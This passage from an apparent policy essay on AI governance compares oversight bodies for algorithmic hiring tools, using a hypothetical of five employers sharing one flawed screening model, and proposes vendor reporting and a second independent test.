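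### Who should have a seat

Sahoo and colleagues want the communities most exposed to military AI to lead the committees that control it. They argue that this is fair, since these people suffer the consequences, and that people who live under surveillance may know things about how it works in practice that a university researcher does not.

Their committee would have eight to ten members:

- two or three technical researchers
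- one or two specialists in ethics or policy
- two or three representatives of affected communities
- one lawyer
- optionally, one or two outside experts

The communities would choose their own representatives, who would have full votes, independent legal advice and pay of perhaps $50 to $100 an hour. Without pay, only people who could afford to volunteer would serve.

But two or three seats would not let a community lead. Sahoo and colleagues say that community objections should be able to block a project, yet in their example two community members would need three more votes for a veto. As a compromise, the community members could be allowed to suspend a project for a month and require a written answer to their objections. This would give them some power of their own without letting two people the public had not elected make the final decision.

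Deciding who represents a community can also be hard. Rejected job applicants do not know one another, and most are unaware that they failed the same test. Trade unions and disability organisations could speak for some of them. A committee on hiring software could also choose a few members at random from recent applicants, much as courts choose juries.

The body Rosenbacke and colleagues propose reserves no seats for affected people. Its five to seven members would come from AI safety research, public health or a similar field, investment, law or supervision, and an industry that uses AI. In the hiring case, the industry seat might go to an employer. Their plan is stronger on independence from funders. No company or fund being judged could hold a seat, no contributor could provide more than 20% of the money, and only the other members could remove a member.

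These two sets of rules would work well together. If the body has a veto, an elected legislature should also decide the grounds for using it, so that the body only has to judge whether a case meets them.

### Five employers, one hiring model

Suppose again that five employers use the same hiring model, which wrongly rejects the same 10% of good candidates everywhere.

Only the applicants experience all five rejections, but they rarely know which software the employers used. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). A notice would be more useful if it named the vendor, so that applicants could compare vendors across their rejections. The requirement also needs enforcing. A state audit called New York City's enforcement of its own law on hiring software "ineffective" and criticised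 its handling of complaints, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

At least one applicant has linked his rejections to a single tool, alleging in a lawsuit against the software company Workday that its screening software blocked him from more than 100 jobs (Hale, 2026, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*). Workday denies the claims and says its tools do not make hiring decisions. A court can order a vendor to hand over records that cover many employers, but lawsuits are slow. This one began in 2023, and in June 2026 the judge was still deciding which claims could go ahead, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). The plaintiffs also allege discrimination on grounds such as race, age and disability, and an applicant whom the model underrated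 for other reasons would have a weaker case.

Most of the bodies discussed so far would probably never hear about the problem. The employers' ethics boards would see nothing unusual, and only someone at the vendor who compared customers would have reason to consult an advice service. An ethics review would have examined the model before it had five customers. The planned standards body and the embedded evaluators focus on frontier models. A government panel could choose to study hiring software, but it would have to think of the problem first.

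In this case, most of the delay would come before anyone noticed the problem. Once a body knew about it, the body could often respond quickly. Stanford's ethicists deliver a report in about two weeks, and METR's study of Anthropic took eleven weeks. The European Systemic Risk Board, however, took almost three years to go from warnings to recommendations.

Even a veto might not help much. If a regulator banned the model and all five employers switched to another shared one with the same error rate, 10% of good candidates would still fail everywhere, though not the same people. A second, different test for everyone the vendor rejects would help more. If it independently rejected 10% of good candidates, only 1% would fail both. To require such a test, a body would need the power to set conditions as well as to approve or ban the model.

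| Type of body | Who starts the process | Whose data it sees | Power | Funding | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Company ethics board** | The company, its staff or the board | One company's, if the company shares it | Mostly advice; some decisions bind | The company, sometimes through a trust | Varies from nothing to full decisions |
| **Advice service** | Whoever has a question | What that person reveals | Advice | Grants, institutions, donations or fees | Some anonymised cases |
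| **Ethics review** | A rule of the funder, university or publisher | One project's plan or paper | Can hold up approval, money or publication | The institution; many reviewers are volunteers | Little about individual projects |
| **Government panel** | The panel or a government | Mostly published research; in finance, supervisors' data | Advice; an EU alert lets the Commission act; in finance, act or explain | Mostly public money | Reports and warnings |
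| **Standards body (SAFA, as planned)** | Member companies | Members' incident reports and perhaps their models | None announced | Members | Standards; the rest is undecided |
| **Embedded evaluator** | An agreement with the company | One company's models and internal records | Findings and advice | Donations, in METR's case | Redacted reports |
| **Veto committee (proposed)** | A committee member, researcher or community representative | One university's grants, licences and contracts | Veto | The university | Decisions and reasons |

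The biggest gap is that no body has both the power to act and the data it would need. The ethics review and the veto committee can stop something, but each sees only one project or one university. Government panels can consider a whole industry, but the AI panels have no right to a hiring vendor's records. An evaluator inside the vendor could see all five employers, but nobody has proposed putting one there.

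The people who suffer the harm also have few ways to start the process. An advice service can be open to them, since about half of the services that Taylor and colleagues surveyed accept questions from research participants or their families. But the service would learn little from a single applicant's question unless it could match it with others about the same vendor.

A public authority could fill both gaps without a veto. Large hiring vendors would send it a yearly count of applicants rejected by all of their customers, and it would also take complaints from applicants. If it found the same people being rejected by every employer, it could recommend a second test to the vendor, which can fix the problem for all five employers at once. The vendor would have 90 days to adopt the test or explain why not. With yearly reports, the authority could spot the pattern within about a year and have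 an answer three months later. If the vendor refused without a good reason, the authority would need the power to make the second test a condition of selling the software.
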